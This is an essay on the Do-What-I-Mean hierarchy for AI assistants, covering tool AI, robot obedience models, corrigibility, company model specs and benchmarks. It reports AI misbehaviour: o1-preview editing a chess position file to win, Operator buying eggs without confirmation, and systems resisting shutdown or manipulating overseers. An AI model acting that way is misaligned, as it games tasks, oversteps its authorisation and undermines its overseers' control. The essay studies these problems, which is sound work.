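Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* takes the case for stopping at a low level about as far as it can go. The genie's builders would prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It could understand drugs, tissues and machinery extremely well but would have only crude models of people, and perhaps of itself. The name comes from B. F. Skinner's school of psychologists, who avoided talking about what goes on inside the mind.

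The restriction might reduce several dangers. The system could not simulate people so accurately that the simulations were conscious, and it would be poor at manipulating its programmers. It would be less able to improve its own intelligence. It would also not model hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, which Arbital lists as a separate danger.

Arbital does not apply the restriction to the Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy, but the definitions of the levels suggest where it would bite.

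| Level | What the system must model about minds | Does the restriction allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Yes |
| 1 | Nothing beyond a list of things people care about | Yes |
| 2 | What the user expects | Only with a crude model of beliefs |
| 3 | Why the user made the request | No, apart from a possible exception for programmers |
| 4 and 5 | How people would change their minds | No |

The exception would let the system have a better model of some of its programmers' intentions, as long as the model wasn't good enough for the system to manipulate them. But a model good enough to be useful may also be nearly good enough for manipulation, because a Level 2 system that can list what the doctor doesn't expect has also listed what a dishonest report would leave out.

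The builders would need to detect every case in which the system begins to model a person, even indirectly. A medical system predicting whether a daily pill will control a tumour for five years, for example, has to predict whether the patient will keep taking it. Human reviewers could approve each new subject, but if the system needed a new model involving people every second, the reviewers would have 86,400 to check each day.

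In a comment preserved on Arbital, Christiano wrote that the idea of a system that doesn't think about people was too improbable to deserve much attention yet. He doubted that anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness for safety unless the world was very well coordinated and every reasonable alternative had failed. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argued that if a system is safe only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble some other way.

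That second objection is a good reason not to rely on the restriction alone, but a weaker reason to reject it as a backup, since a faulty system that cannot predict its programmers' reactions should be easier to catch than one that can. Arbital concedes that the restriction is severe and would block some obvious ways of finding out what people value, even for limited tasks. The builders would still have to solve most of the other problems of making a safe genie, including corrigibility.

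### When checking takes too long

The main reason to move to a higher level is that people don't have time to check every plan. Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to check a plan and the system produces one every second. Keeping up would take 300 doctors working around the clock. A Level 1 list could cut the number of bad plans, as the earlier vetting calculation showed, but someone would still have to read every plan that remains.

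Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on genies and sovereigns, adds that competition makes this worse. Checking in once a day might be a small burden, but if a person had to understand every decision about how the system used its internal resources, the system could become too slow to compete with systems without oversight. The people paying for oversight would also see little benefit on most days, because it would mainly prevent rare disasters.

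Even a doctor with plenty of time would miss some harms. Suppose the plan uses the hospital's last dose of a drug that another patient will need tomorrow. The doctor is thinking about the current patient and may not ask where the dose comes from. A Level 1 system would mention the problem only if its list covered other patients. A Level 2 system would mention it only if it recognised that the doctor expected the hospital to have more. A Level 3 system could infer that a doctor who wants this patient to live probably cares about the other patient too.

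Grace doubts that a preview helps much if the system misunderstands its user's values. The future is too large to describe in full, so the system has to choose what to mention. It can flag a detail only if it predicts that the user might object. If it is wrong about the user's values in a way it hasn't detected, the preview will probably leave out the detail that matters. This is a reason to give the system a better model of its user, but it also means that the doctor's check depends on that model more than it appears to.

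### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky proposed a way to keep people in charge without giving the machine any goals of its own. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why it did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Karnofsky thought that switching on a superintelligence designed to be benevolent would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He wrote that complex plans usually fail when nobody gets feedback along the way.

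Karnofsky's model for a safer machine was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can reject. Nothing in its design would lead it to trick anyone into taking a particular road. A tool AI would likewise calculate which action would maximise some quantity and then summarise the result for a person, whereas an agent would make the same calculation and carry out the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could usually separate the calculation from the action, so they could choose to display a plan instead of executing it.

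*Tools versus agents*, a reply to his proposal, illustrates it with an AI that has to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a person reading both would reject it.

Yudkowsky answered that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and that its safety depends on the program that implements it. He agreed that planning and acting differ, but asked how the machine would explain its plan. If someone asks a chess computer why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. If a medical system recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted.

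The builders could have the system choose its explanations by their effect on the user, but then they have to specify the effect they want. One commenter imagined asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. A system that scored explanations by how good the outcome was might tell lies that led the user to do the right thing, and one that scored them by the user's happiness might persuade the user to take drugs.

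Karnofsky could answer that his tool fills in a standard display, as Google Maps does, instead of choosing its explanations this way, and that nothing in the program rewards it for the user's reaction. This avoids the problem in the commenter's example, but a standard display works only when people already know how to read the plan. Google Maps can show a route without a model of the driver, but a new cancer treatment with ten thousand steps needs a summary, and a good summary depends on what the doctor already believes. A Level 0 tool would therefore be hard to understand, while a Level 2 tool would need some of the knowledge that makes manipulation possible.

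People may also turn a tool into an agent. A systems administrator, commenting beneath Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described writing programs that answer a question, then letting the reliable ones act with as little human input as possible. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without asking permission, as when a car adjusts its fuel mixture. Bostrom added that the search for an answer might itself develop plans. If that was likely, he thought it could be better to build an agent openly, so that its programmers could see which criteria would determine its actions.

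Yudkowsky did not deny that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent. Karnofsky's proposal improves on executing the top-scoring plan when people can read the plans, but it helps least with the tasks for which a superhuman planner would be most useful.

### When a genie becomes a sovereign

Bostrom wanted a genie to serve the intention behind a command rather than its exact wording, but he thought a genie good enough at this would be close to a sovereign. Suppose a system can predict every request the doctor would make and every plan the doctor would veto. It would learn almost nothing by waiting for a request, so it would do much the same things if its builders let it start work as soon as it predicted one.

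Grace describes oversight and the machine's self-direction as substitutes, because the more people direct a machine, the less it needs to direct itself. Moving up the hierarchy makes it possible to replace oversight with self-direction but doesn't require it. A Level 4 system can correctly predict what the doctor would say and still wait for the doctor to say it, just as a warning came out ahead in the warn-or-act calculation even when the system was fairly sure.

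Waiting is most valuable when the prediction is wrong. It also gives the doctor power over the outcome, which Bostrom considered a mixed benefit. The operator of an oracle or genie can use it foolishly or corruptly. Builders could design a sovereign to resist such misuse, but they would have to get its goals right the first time. Bostrom saw the genie as a compromise between an oracle and a sovereign that might share many of the disadvantages of both, and he thought the three would be hard to rank by safety.

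### Should a robot obey?

A system that models its user's preferences will sometimes predict that an order is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens if the system then disobeys, and presents its model as a formal version of the idea behind Teitelman's DWIM.

In the model, a person and a robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows what that is. Each round, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else. The person tends to order better actions more often:

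P(order *a*) ∝ exp(*Q*(*a*) / β)

*Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a* to the person, and β measures how error-prone they are. When β is close to zero, they almost always order the best action, and when it is very large, they order at random. (In the inverse reward design formula, by contrast, a larger β meant a more skilful designer.)

Suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs for 100 similar patients. If drug A is better by 2.2 points and β is 1, the doctor orders it about 90 times and mistakenly orders drug B about ten times. A blindly obedient robot carries out all ten mistaken orders. A robot that has inferred from many earlier orders that drug A is better disobeys those ten and gives every patient drug A.

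Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. This robot weighs everything the person might want by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected value. Obeying is always one of its options, so considering the others cannot lower its average performance. Over time, it learns to follow an order only when the order is the best action. Its advantage over the obedient robot is eventually larger when the person makes more errors, but it learns more slowly from that person because their orders are less informative.

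All of this assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. Suppose the doctor ordered drug B for those ten patients because they were allergic to A, and the robot's model doesn't include allergies. The robot sees the same 90 orders for A and ten for B and draws the same conclusion. It then overrules the doctor, whose orders were all correct, and harms the ten patients.

The researchers tested this kind of error in simulations with ten possible actions and, by default, ten features that determined how much the person valued each action. They removed features from the robot's model or added irrelevant ones.

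| Robot's model of what the person values | How often it obeys | Result compared with blind obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Less as it learns | Better |
| Has extra, irrelevant features | More than with the correct model | Better |
| Lacks some features | Less than it should | Can be worse |

A robot whose model of the user is missing features can't explain good orders, so it treats them as mistakes. One whose model has extra features can explain more orders, so it is more likely to obey. If a system is going to overrule its user, a crude model of the user is therefore more dangerous than an elaborate one. This weakens the case for a simple version of Level 3, but not the case for staying at a level where the system has no authority to overrule anyone.

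Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect that its model of a person's preferences is missing features. One type of robot estimates those preferences by finding the ones that would make the person's orders most likely. After a single order, its estimate should nearly always lead it to do what was ordered, unless no preferences in its model could make that order best. In the test, the robot obeyed the first ten orders while checking whether its estimate from each one would have led it to do the same. If this failed too often, the robot kept obeying. With this check, it did better when features were missing and no worse when they weren't.

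This robot acted the same even if it misjudged how error-prone the person was, though such a mistake could change the actions of the theoretically best robot. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that until then designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

The model leaves out the option that Arbital recommends at Level 4. Its robot can obey or override, but it cannot tell the doctor that drug B looks like a mistake and wait for an answer. In the allergy case, one sentence from the doctor would have corrected the robot. The simulations also assumed that rounds were independent and that people's errors followed the formula. Milli and Dragan's later results give some reason to doubt the second assumption. More recent work on when a robot should refuse includes *When Robots Say No* (2025), which cites the obedience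 paper and introduces a benchmark for what it calls empathic ethical disobedience.

### Do what I mean and check

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, argued in 2024 that developers were more likely to build their first AGI to follow instructions than to pursue human values, and that following instructions was also the safer goal. He called one version of this goal "do what I mean and check", or DWIMAC. The system learns what people tend to mean by their words, and checks with the person in charge before doing anything consequential.

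Herd compared an obedient system to a good employee. If the boss asks for more sales of one product, the employee won't get them by taking customers from another of the company's products. Even an employee who is certain that the boss secretly wants a holiday won't clear the boss's calendar for a month without asking. Herd would have the system interpret requests no higher than Level 3 and use any insight above that only to ask a question.

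Herd thought the person in charge could also use the system to improve its own alignment. They could tell it to be honest, ask how it would interpret various commands, and shut it down for repairs if they disliked the answers. This requires a system that already more or less follows instructions and becomes more capable slowly enough for people to keep up. Herd estimated that language models then understood what people meant more than 90% of the time, which he thought might be enough with diligent questioning. If the person stops asking questions, Yudkowsky's worry about systems that are right 99% of the time applies.

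A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd thought that developers were even more likely to try instruction-following and that it would be harder than he had expected. A system whose main goal is to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that instruction. If it is sent for coffee, for example, a new order would stop it from fetching the coffee. He suggested making the next instruction more important than the current one, but such a system would resist being shut down, since it could not follow instructions while switched off. His remedy, which he admitted felt like "a clumsy hack", was to rank shutdown first, openness to new instructions second and the current task third.

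Developers also train systems to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems. Herd worried that a system with memory could think about how these goals fit together and settle on an interpretation nobody had predicted. One reader argued that obedience would not be enough, because a system that weighs a user's request against harm to others has to understand and apply human values. Herd agreed that this required understanding those values well, but still expected developers to put instructions first so they would keep the ability to correct the system.

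### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that developers make corrigibility an AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applied the proposal to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. Such a system would aim above all to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it.

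If someone asked a corrigible system for coffee, it would confirm that they wanted the coffee hot and black, check that the cup wouldn't burn them and that nobody would mind it taking the coffee, and then do as it was told. Harms thought such a system would need little built-in knowledge of human values, since the person giving the orders would remain responsible for them. It would still need some idea of what people expected and might object to, which puts it at about Level 2. It would use anything it learned about people's deeper preferences to inform them, not to overrule them.

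Harms wanted corrigibility to be a system's only goal because almost any other goal gives the system reasons to resist correction. He also hoped that a mostly corrigible system would let people repair its remaining faults, whereas one with slightly wrong values would defend those values.

Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher who debated Harms in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, doubted that the plan would make a superintelligence behave better on an early enough attempt. By late 2025, he had persuaded Harms that the hope of gradual repair faced a serious difficulty, because a system might behave almost perfectly and still need a completely different design to behave perfectly. Harms compared this to an engine that stops making a worrying noise after some adjustments but may still have the fault. An engineer normally finds out by running the engine, but testing a superintelligence this way could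 be fatal.

Harms also found a disastrous error in his own mathematics. He had measured a person's power by how well things went when their actions expressed a given set of values, minus how well things went when their actions expressed different ones. A system could score well by serving people only in hypothetical cases where their actions did not match their values, and ruining the world whenever the two did match, as they usually do in real life. He withdrew the formula and noted that no other researcher who read it seemed to have spotted the problem. He still thought corrigibility was the best available target, but he told Robert Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no experimental work on it had followed.

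A system that empowers the doctor also has to distinguish informing them from manipulating them. A Level 2 model of what the doctor expects may not be enough to tell whether a warning helps them decide or pushes them towards one answer. Harms considered this distinction the hardest part of understanding corrigibility.

Herd and Harms disagree about how much a system should infer, but both would let it know more about its user than it may act on. For an obedient system, that rule seems better than stopping at any fixed level. If a doctor can read and judge the whole plan, Level 2 is a reasonable place to stop, since the system reports surprises and the doctor supplies the values. If the plan is too long or too strange to read, the system needs a Level 3 model to decide what the doctor should see. The doctor then depends on the system to answer honestly, and getting it to do so is the unsolved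 problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Level 4 is useful for warnings. None of this requires giving the system authority to override the doctor's decision.

### A user with bad aims

Suppose the doctor wants the patient dead. A Level 0 system would search for a fatal dose as readily as for a cure. A Level 1 system could point out that the dose would harm the patient, but the doctor already knows that. A Level 2 system would report anything the doctor had not expected, such as a nurse arriving early. A Level 3 system could infer the purpose of a vaguely worded request and suggest a better poison. A Level 4 system could infer that the doctor would prefer a different poison if they knew this one would show up in a blood test, and warn them.

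Greater understanding therefore makes an obedient system more useful to a murderer. A Level 5 system might refuse, either because the doctor would reject the plan on reflection or because the system also considers what the patient would want, but it would then no longer be obedient.

Harms accepts this consequence. He believes that a corrigible system, ordered to build a biological weapon, should check repeatedly that the person understands what they are asking for, and then build it. He thinks misuse is probably the greatest flaw in his proposal. He would distinguish the few people with authority over the system from its ordinary users, so that it could refuse a user's request for a weapon because those in authority had told it to refuse. The people in authority could still misuse the system. Arbital similarly warns that programmers may be tempted to misuse their position if they can have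 every wish granted without effort or danger.

Herd worries more about how many people have an obedient superintelligence, since each additional person might use theirs to attack first. He thinks governments may have to limit that number. In a comment on Grace's reading guide, the science writer Clay Farris Naff pointed to rulers from Henry VIII to Stalin and argued that an AI should be able to refuse a genocidal command. Builders can add such a refusal, but it gives the system a goal that competes with obedience, which Harms wanted to avoid. They could instead require several people to approve a dangerous order, as with a nuclear launch. That would stop a single doctor who wanted to kill a patient, but it would fail if the hospital's directors all wanted the patient dead.

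## How far up the hierarchy do today's AI assistants go?

Yudkowsky's hierarchy starts with a machine that has only a task and adds knowledge of people one level at a time. Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work in nearly the opposite order, first training a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. To predict how a letter of complaint will continue, it helps to know what annoyed the writer and what would satisfy them. The network therefore learns a great deal about what people want before it has a user or a task. Given a request to cure a patient's cancer, it may continue with a second request or an angry reply from a forum.

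Developers then train the network to treat the text as a request and answer it helpfully. This second stage relies on what the network learned in the first. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect Anthropic's model Claude to reason with human concepts because it learned from human text.

Language models start by learning from large amounts of text, which Arbital mentions only at Level 3, so they never pass through anything like Level 0. The levels therefore don't describe stages in building an assistant. They can still describe its behavior, but only one action at a time. The same assistant may correctly guess why a doctor wants a scan (Level 3) but fail to mention that the result will arrive a month late (Level 2).

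Builders of language models also can't easily stop at a low level of the hierarchy by keeping knowledge of people out of the system, as the behaviorist genie requires. Removing everything about people from the training text would leave very little. A model that can write a convincing con artist for a novel already has some of the knowledge it would need to deceive its user. Builders can still choose how they train the model to use that knowledge.

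### What three companies ask of their models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published a long document about how their models should behave. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution is more than 20,000 words long (Rozenshtein, 2026, *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*). Its contributors include several Claude models and Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI in 2012. OpenAI regularly revises its equivalent, the Model Spec.

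Microsoft's code of conduct is a 37-page draft (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Microsoft opened the draft to public comment in September 2026 and was not yet using it to train models. It covers only the company's own MAI models, not the other models Microsoft hosts (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*).

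The hierarchy has one "I", the user, but a commercial assistant has several parties to understand. Anthropic puts itself first, then "operators", the businesses that build products on Claude, then the people who use those products. Microsoft puts its code first, operators' policies second and users' preferences third. OpenAI has a similar chain of command and explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it tells its models to follow both the "letter and spirit" of instructions with more authority.

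Suppose a hospital tells its assistant to discuss only appointments, and a patient writes that they have taken twice their prescribed dose. An assistant that followed the rule literally would change the subject, but the hospital surely wants it to tell the patient to get medical help. To do what the hospital means, the assistant has to infer the wishes of an organisation that isn't taking part in the conversation.

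An assistant also needs a rule for whose words count as instructions. Microsoft's draft gives no authority by default to files, web pages, the output of software tools or messages from other AI systems. Without such a rule, a very obliging assistant would carry out an order that a stranger had hidden in a web page.

The table places some of the companies' provisions at the nearest level.

| Nearest level | What the company asks for | Company | What the model should do |
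|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Show people operations with lasting effects before running them | Microsoft | Let people check |
| 1 | Fill in missing details while controlling side effects | OpenAI | Act with care |
| 3 | Attend to underlying goals and unstated standards | Anthropic | Act on a sensible reading |
| 3 | Work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent | OpenAI | Ask if necessary |
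| 4 | Point out a decision that looks mistaken, then respect it | Anthropic | Warn |
| None | Fail at the task if success would meaningfully violate the code | Microsoft | Stop or refuse |

Level 2 is absent because none of these provisions calls for a model to compare its forecast with what the user expects. Microsoft's rule about lasting operations comes closest, but a model could follow it by showing the user a command whose consequences the user doesn't understand.

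Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for help with one bug presumably has the underlying goal of making the whole program work. They also expect the program to stay in the same programming language, a standard they wouldn't think to state. But they may not want Claude to rewrite other parts of the program, so a good response might fix the one bug and mention any other bugs it finds.

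OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec tells the assistant to consider which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. Putting the files into labelled folders would be tolerable on almost any reading of the request, and the user could undo it. Deleting them is acceptable on only one reading, and disastrous if that reading is wrong. An assistant following this advice could sort the files into folders without asking, but would ask before deleting anything.

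Anthropic's provision on mistaken decisions is nearly identical to Arbital's advice for Level 4. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about people's long-term well-being and to respect their right to make their own decisions. If these two aims conflict, Claude may be able to serve both by warning the person.

Microsoft's draft mainly limits what a model may do, whatever it knows about its user. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide its actions from human auditors. When it works alone, it must stop once an agreed condition is met, and it needs new authorisation to continue or restart. This resembles Arbital's requirement that a genie's task take a bounded amount of effort. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* had already stated a preference for systems that work on particular problems over unbounded ones with a high degree of autonomy.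 Of the three companies, Microsoft has the stated aim closest to a genie.

### Obedience or good values

The companies disagree more about Level 5. OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own, which rules out anything like a sovereign. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and use its judgement. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, it argued that models need to apply "broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules", though it keeps absolute prohibitions for a few critical behaviours. Claude therefore has some of a sovereign's motives, and it may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. But it doesn't have a sovereign's freedom to act on those motives, because Anthropic currently ranks safety above ethics. Claude should not lie to its overseers or resist shutdown, even if it thinks doing so would be right.

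A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* called this plan wildly optimistic about the chances of teaching a machine complicated values. The commenter's main argument was that builders who design a machine to have values lose their clearest warning sign. If a machine designed only to obey refuses an order, its builders know that something has gone wrong, whereas a refusal from a machine designed to have values may mean that the values are working.

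This is a serious drawback, but even a company that puts human control first has to accept some of it. Hennis noted that a Microsoft model that refuses to finish a job may be working exactly as its designers intended. Any system that won't help a murderer will sometimes refuse, and somebody then has to decide whether the refusal was right. In OpenAI's own example, a user wants help making a bomb, and the model should put safety rules above the request. Refusals work better as an alarm if the permitted reasons for them are few and specific, which is an argument for a short list of prohibitions over a general instruction to be good.

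Following the spirit of rules can also go wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, described the strategy of an earlier Model Spec as "do what I mean". He agreed that models have to follow the spirit of their rules and that language models are good at it, but doubted that this would be enough as they became more capable. He compared the danger to Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which robots must not harm humans, but some eventually conclude that they have a higher duty to protect humanity as a whole, which justifies secretly steering its history. Each step looks like a more faithful reading of the original rule. A model that keeps reinterpreting its rules according to their purpose could move from Level 3 to Level 5 in the same way, even if nobody decided to build a Level 5 system.

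### Gabriel's ranking

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, published a similar-looking ranking in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He distinguished six things a machine might follow: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and values, meaning what the machine morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or society.

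Suppose a smoker asks an assistant to order some cigarettes (the example is not Gabriel's). The last column gives the closest level of the Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy.

| The machine follows | What it might do | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Order any cigarettes, in any quantity | 0 |
| Expressed intentions | Order the usual brand in a normal quantity | 3 |
| Revealed preferences | Reorder every week, since the smoker always buys more | 3 |
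| Informed preferences | Help the smoker quit, if that is what they would want on reflection | 4 or 5 |
| Interests | Do whatever is objectively best for the smoker | None |
| Values | Also consider the people who breathe the smoke | 5, but only roughly |

The two rankings agree most at the bottom and in the middle. Gabriel, like Yudkowsky, thought that a machine following instructions literally could cause harm, and that working out what someone intends takes a lot of knowledge about language and people. But Gabriel separated intentions from revealed preferences, which Arbital's Level 3 combines. A smoker, for example, may say they wish they didn't buy cigarettes but keep buying them.

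Yudkowsky ranked machines by what they understand, while Gabriel ranked the things they might obey. Levels 1 and 2 have no counterpart in Gabriel's list because a machine doesn't obey a list of important things or a forecast of what will surprise someone, but uses them to help a person check a plan. The difference also explains why informed preferences fall between Levels 4 and 5. A Level 4 system that predicts the smoker would rather quit tells them so but normally still places the order, while a Level 5 system acts on the prediction.

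Gabriel's top two entries also depart from what people want. Extrapolated volition starts from people's wishes, however far it develops them, while a person's interests, in Gabriel's sense, are what is good for them whether or not they would ever agree. Gabriel looked beyond preferences because people sometimes want things that harm themselves or others, and people who have had very little may have learned not to want more. A machine that modelled such preferences perfectly would reproduce these problems.

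Because people disagree about morality, Gabriel thought the main task was to find fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true morality and install it. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had hoped that extrapolation would remove much of the disagreement. The published company documents fit Gabriel's approach better than Yudkowsky's in one respect, since people can read the principles and dispute them before a model acts on them. But the companies still write the principles themselves, and a six-week consultation falls far short of general endorsement.

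### What the assistants do

All three documents describe how a company wants its models to behave. OpenAI and Microsoft both call theirs a "north star", and Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always fit the description. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI added in March 2026 to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. Researchers outside these companies have run narrower tests of what models do when a request leaves out information they need.

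*Ambig-SWE* (2025), by Sanidhya Vijayvargiya, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues, tested coding agents on real problems that people had reported in open-source software. A language model rewrote the reports to be vague. The agents then worked from the full report, from the vague report alone, or from the vague report with the chance to question a simulated user who had seen the full one. Asking questions improved the agents' results by up to 74% compared with the vague report alone. An improvement of that size would take an agent from solving 20 problems in 100 to solving about 35.

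The agents were much worse at realising that they needed to ask. They had trouble telling vague reports from complete ones, and tended not to ask questions unless the researchers encouraged them to. The models in the study are now old, and current ones are far better programmers. But an agent can program well and still not know which of two features its user had in mind, so the result may still hold.

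*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), by Chenyang Yang and colleagues, tested how often language models meet requirements that a developer might have for a product but leave out of the instructions. The models met 41.1% of these unstated requirements. Instructions with missing requirements were also twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording, sometimes with a drop in accuracy of more than 20%. A developer may therefore conclude that the assistant understands an unstated requirement, then find that the next version no longer meets it, even though the request hasn't changed.

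These two studies suggest that assistants have a fair but unreliable Level 3 model of what people want, and that in 2025 they were poor at recognising its limits. Failing to recognise those limits is the more dangerous weakness in a Level 3 system that acts on its guesses, because a system that can detect when it is guessing can ask the user instead.

A model can also recognise the wider meaning of a request and choose the narrow one. In 2025, Palisade Research told OpenAI's o1-preview to win against a powerful chess engine and gave it access to the computer running the game. In one run, the model wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that stored the position of the pieces, giving itself a winning position, and the engine resigned. A request to win at chess implies playing by the rules. The model had evidently thought of fair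 play, since it mentioned it, so it is not clear that a better understanding of its user's intentions would have helped. AISI later found the same gap between understanding and action in its tests of Mythos 5, with much more at stake.

Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, made the opposite mistake in February 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked it to find cheap eggs for delivery, and it bought a dozen for $31.43, much of which was delivery charges and tip. Its guess that he wanted eggs was reasonable, but he had only asked it to find them. OpenAI had designed Operator to get the user's confirmation before a purchase, which would have taken Fowler a few seconds to give.
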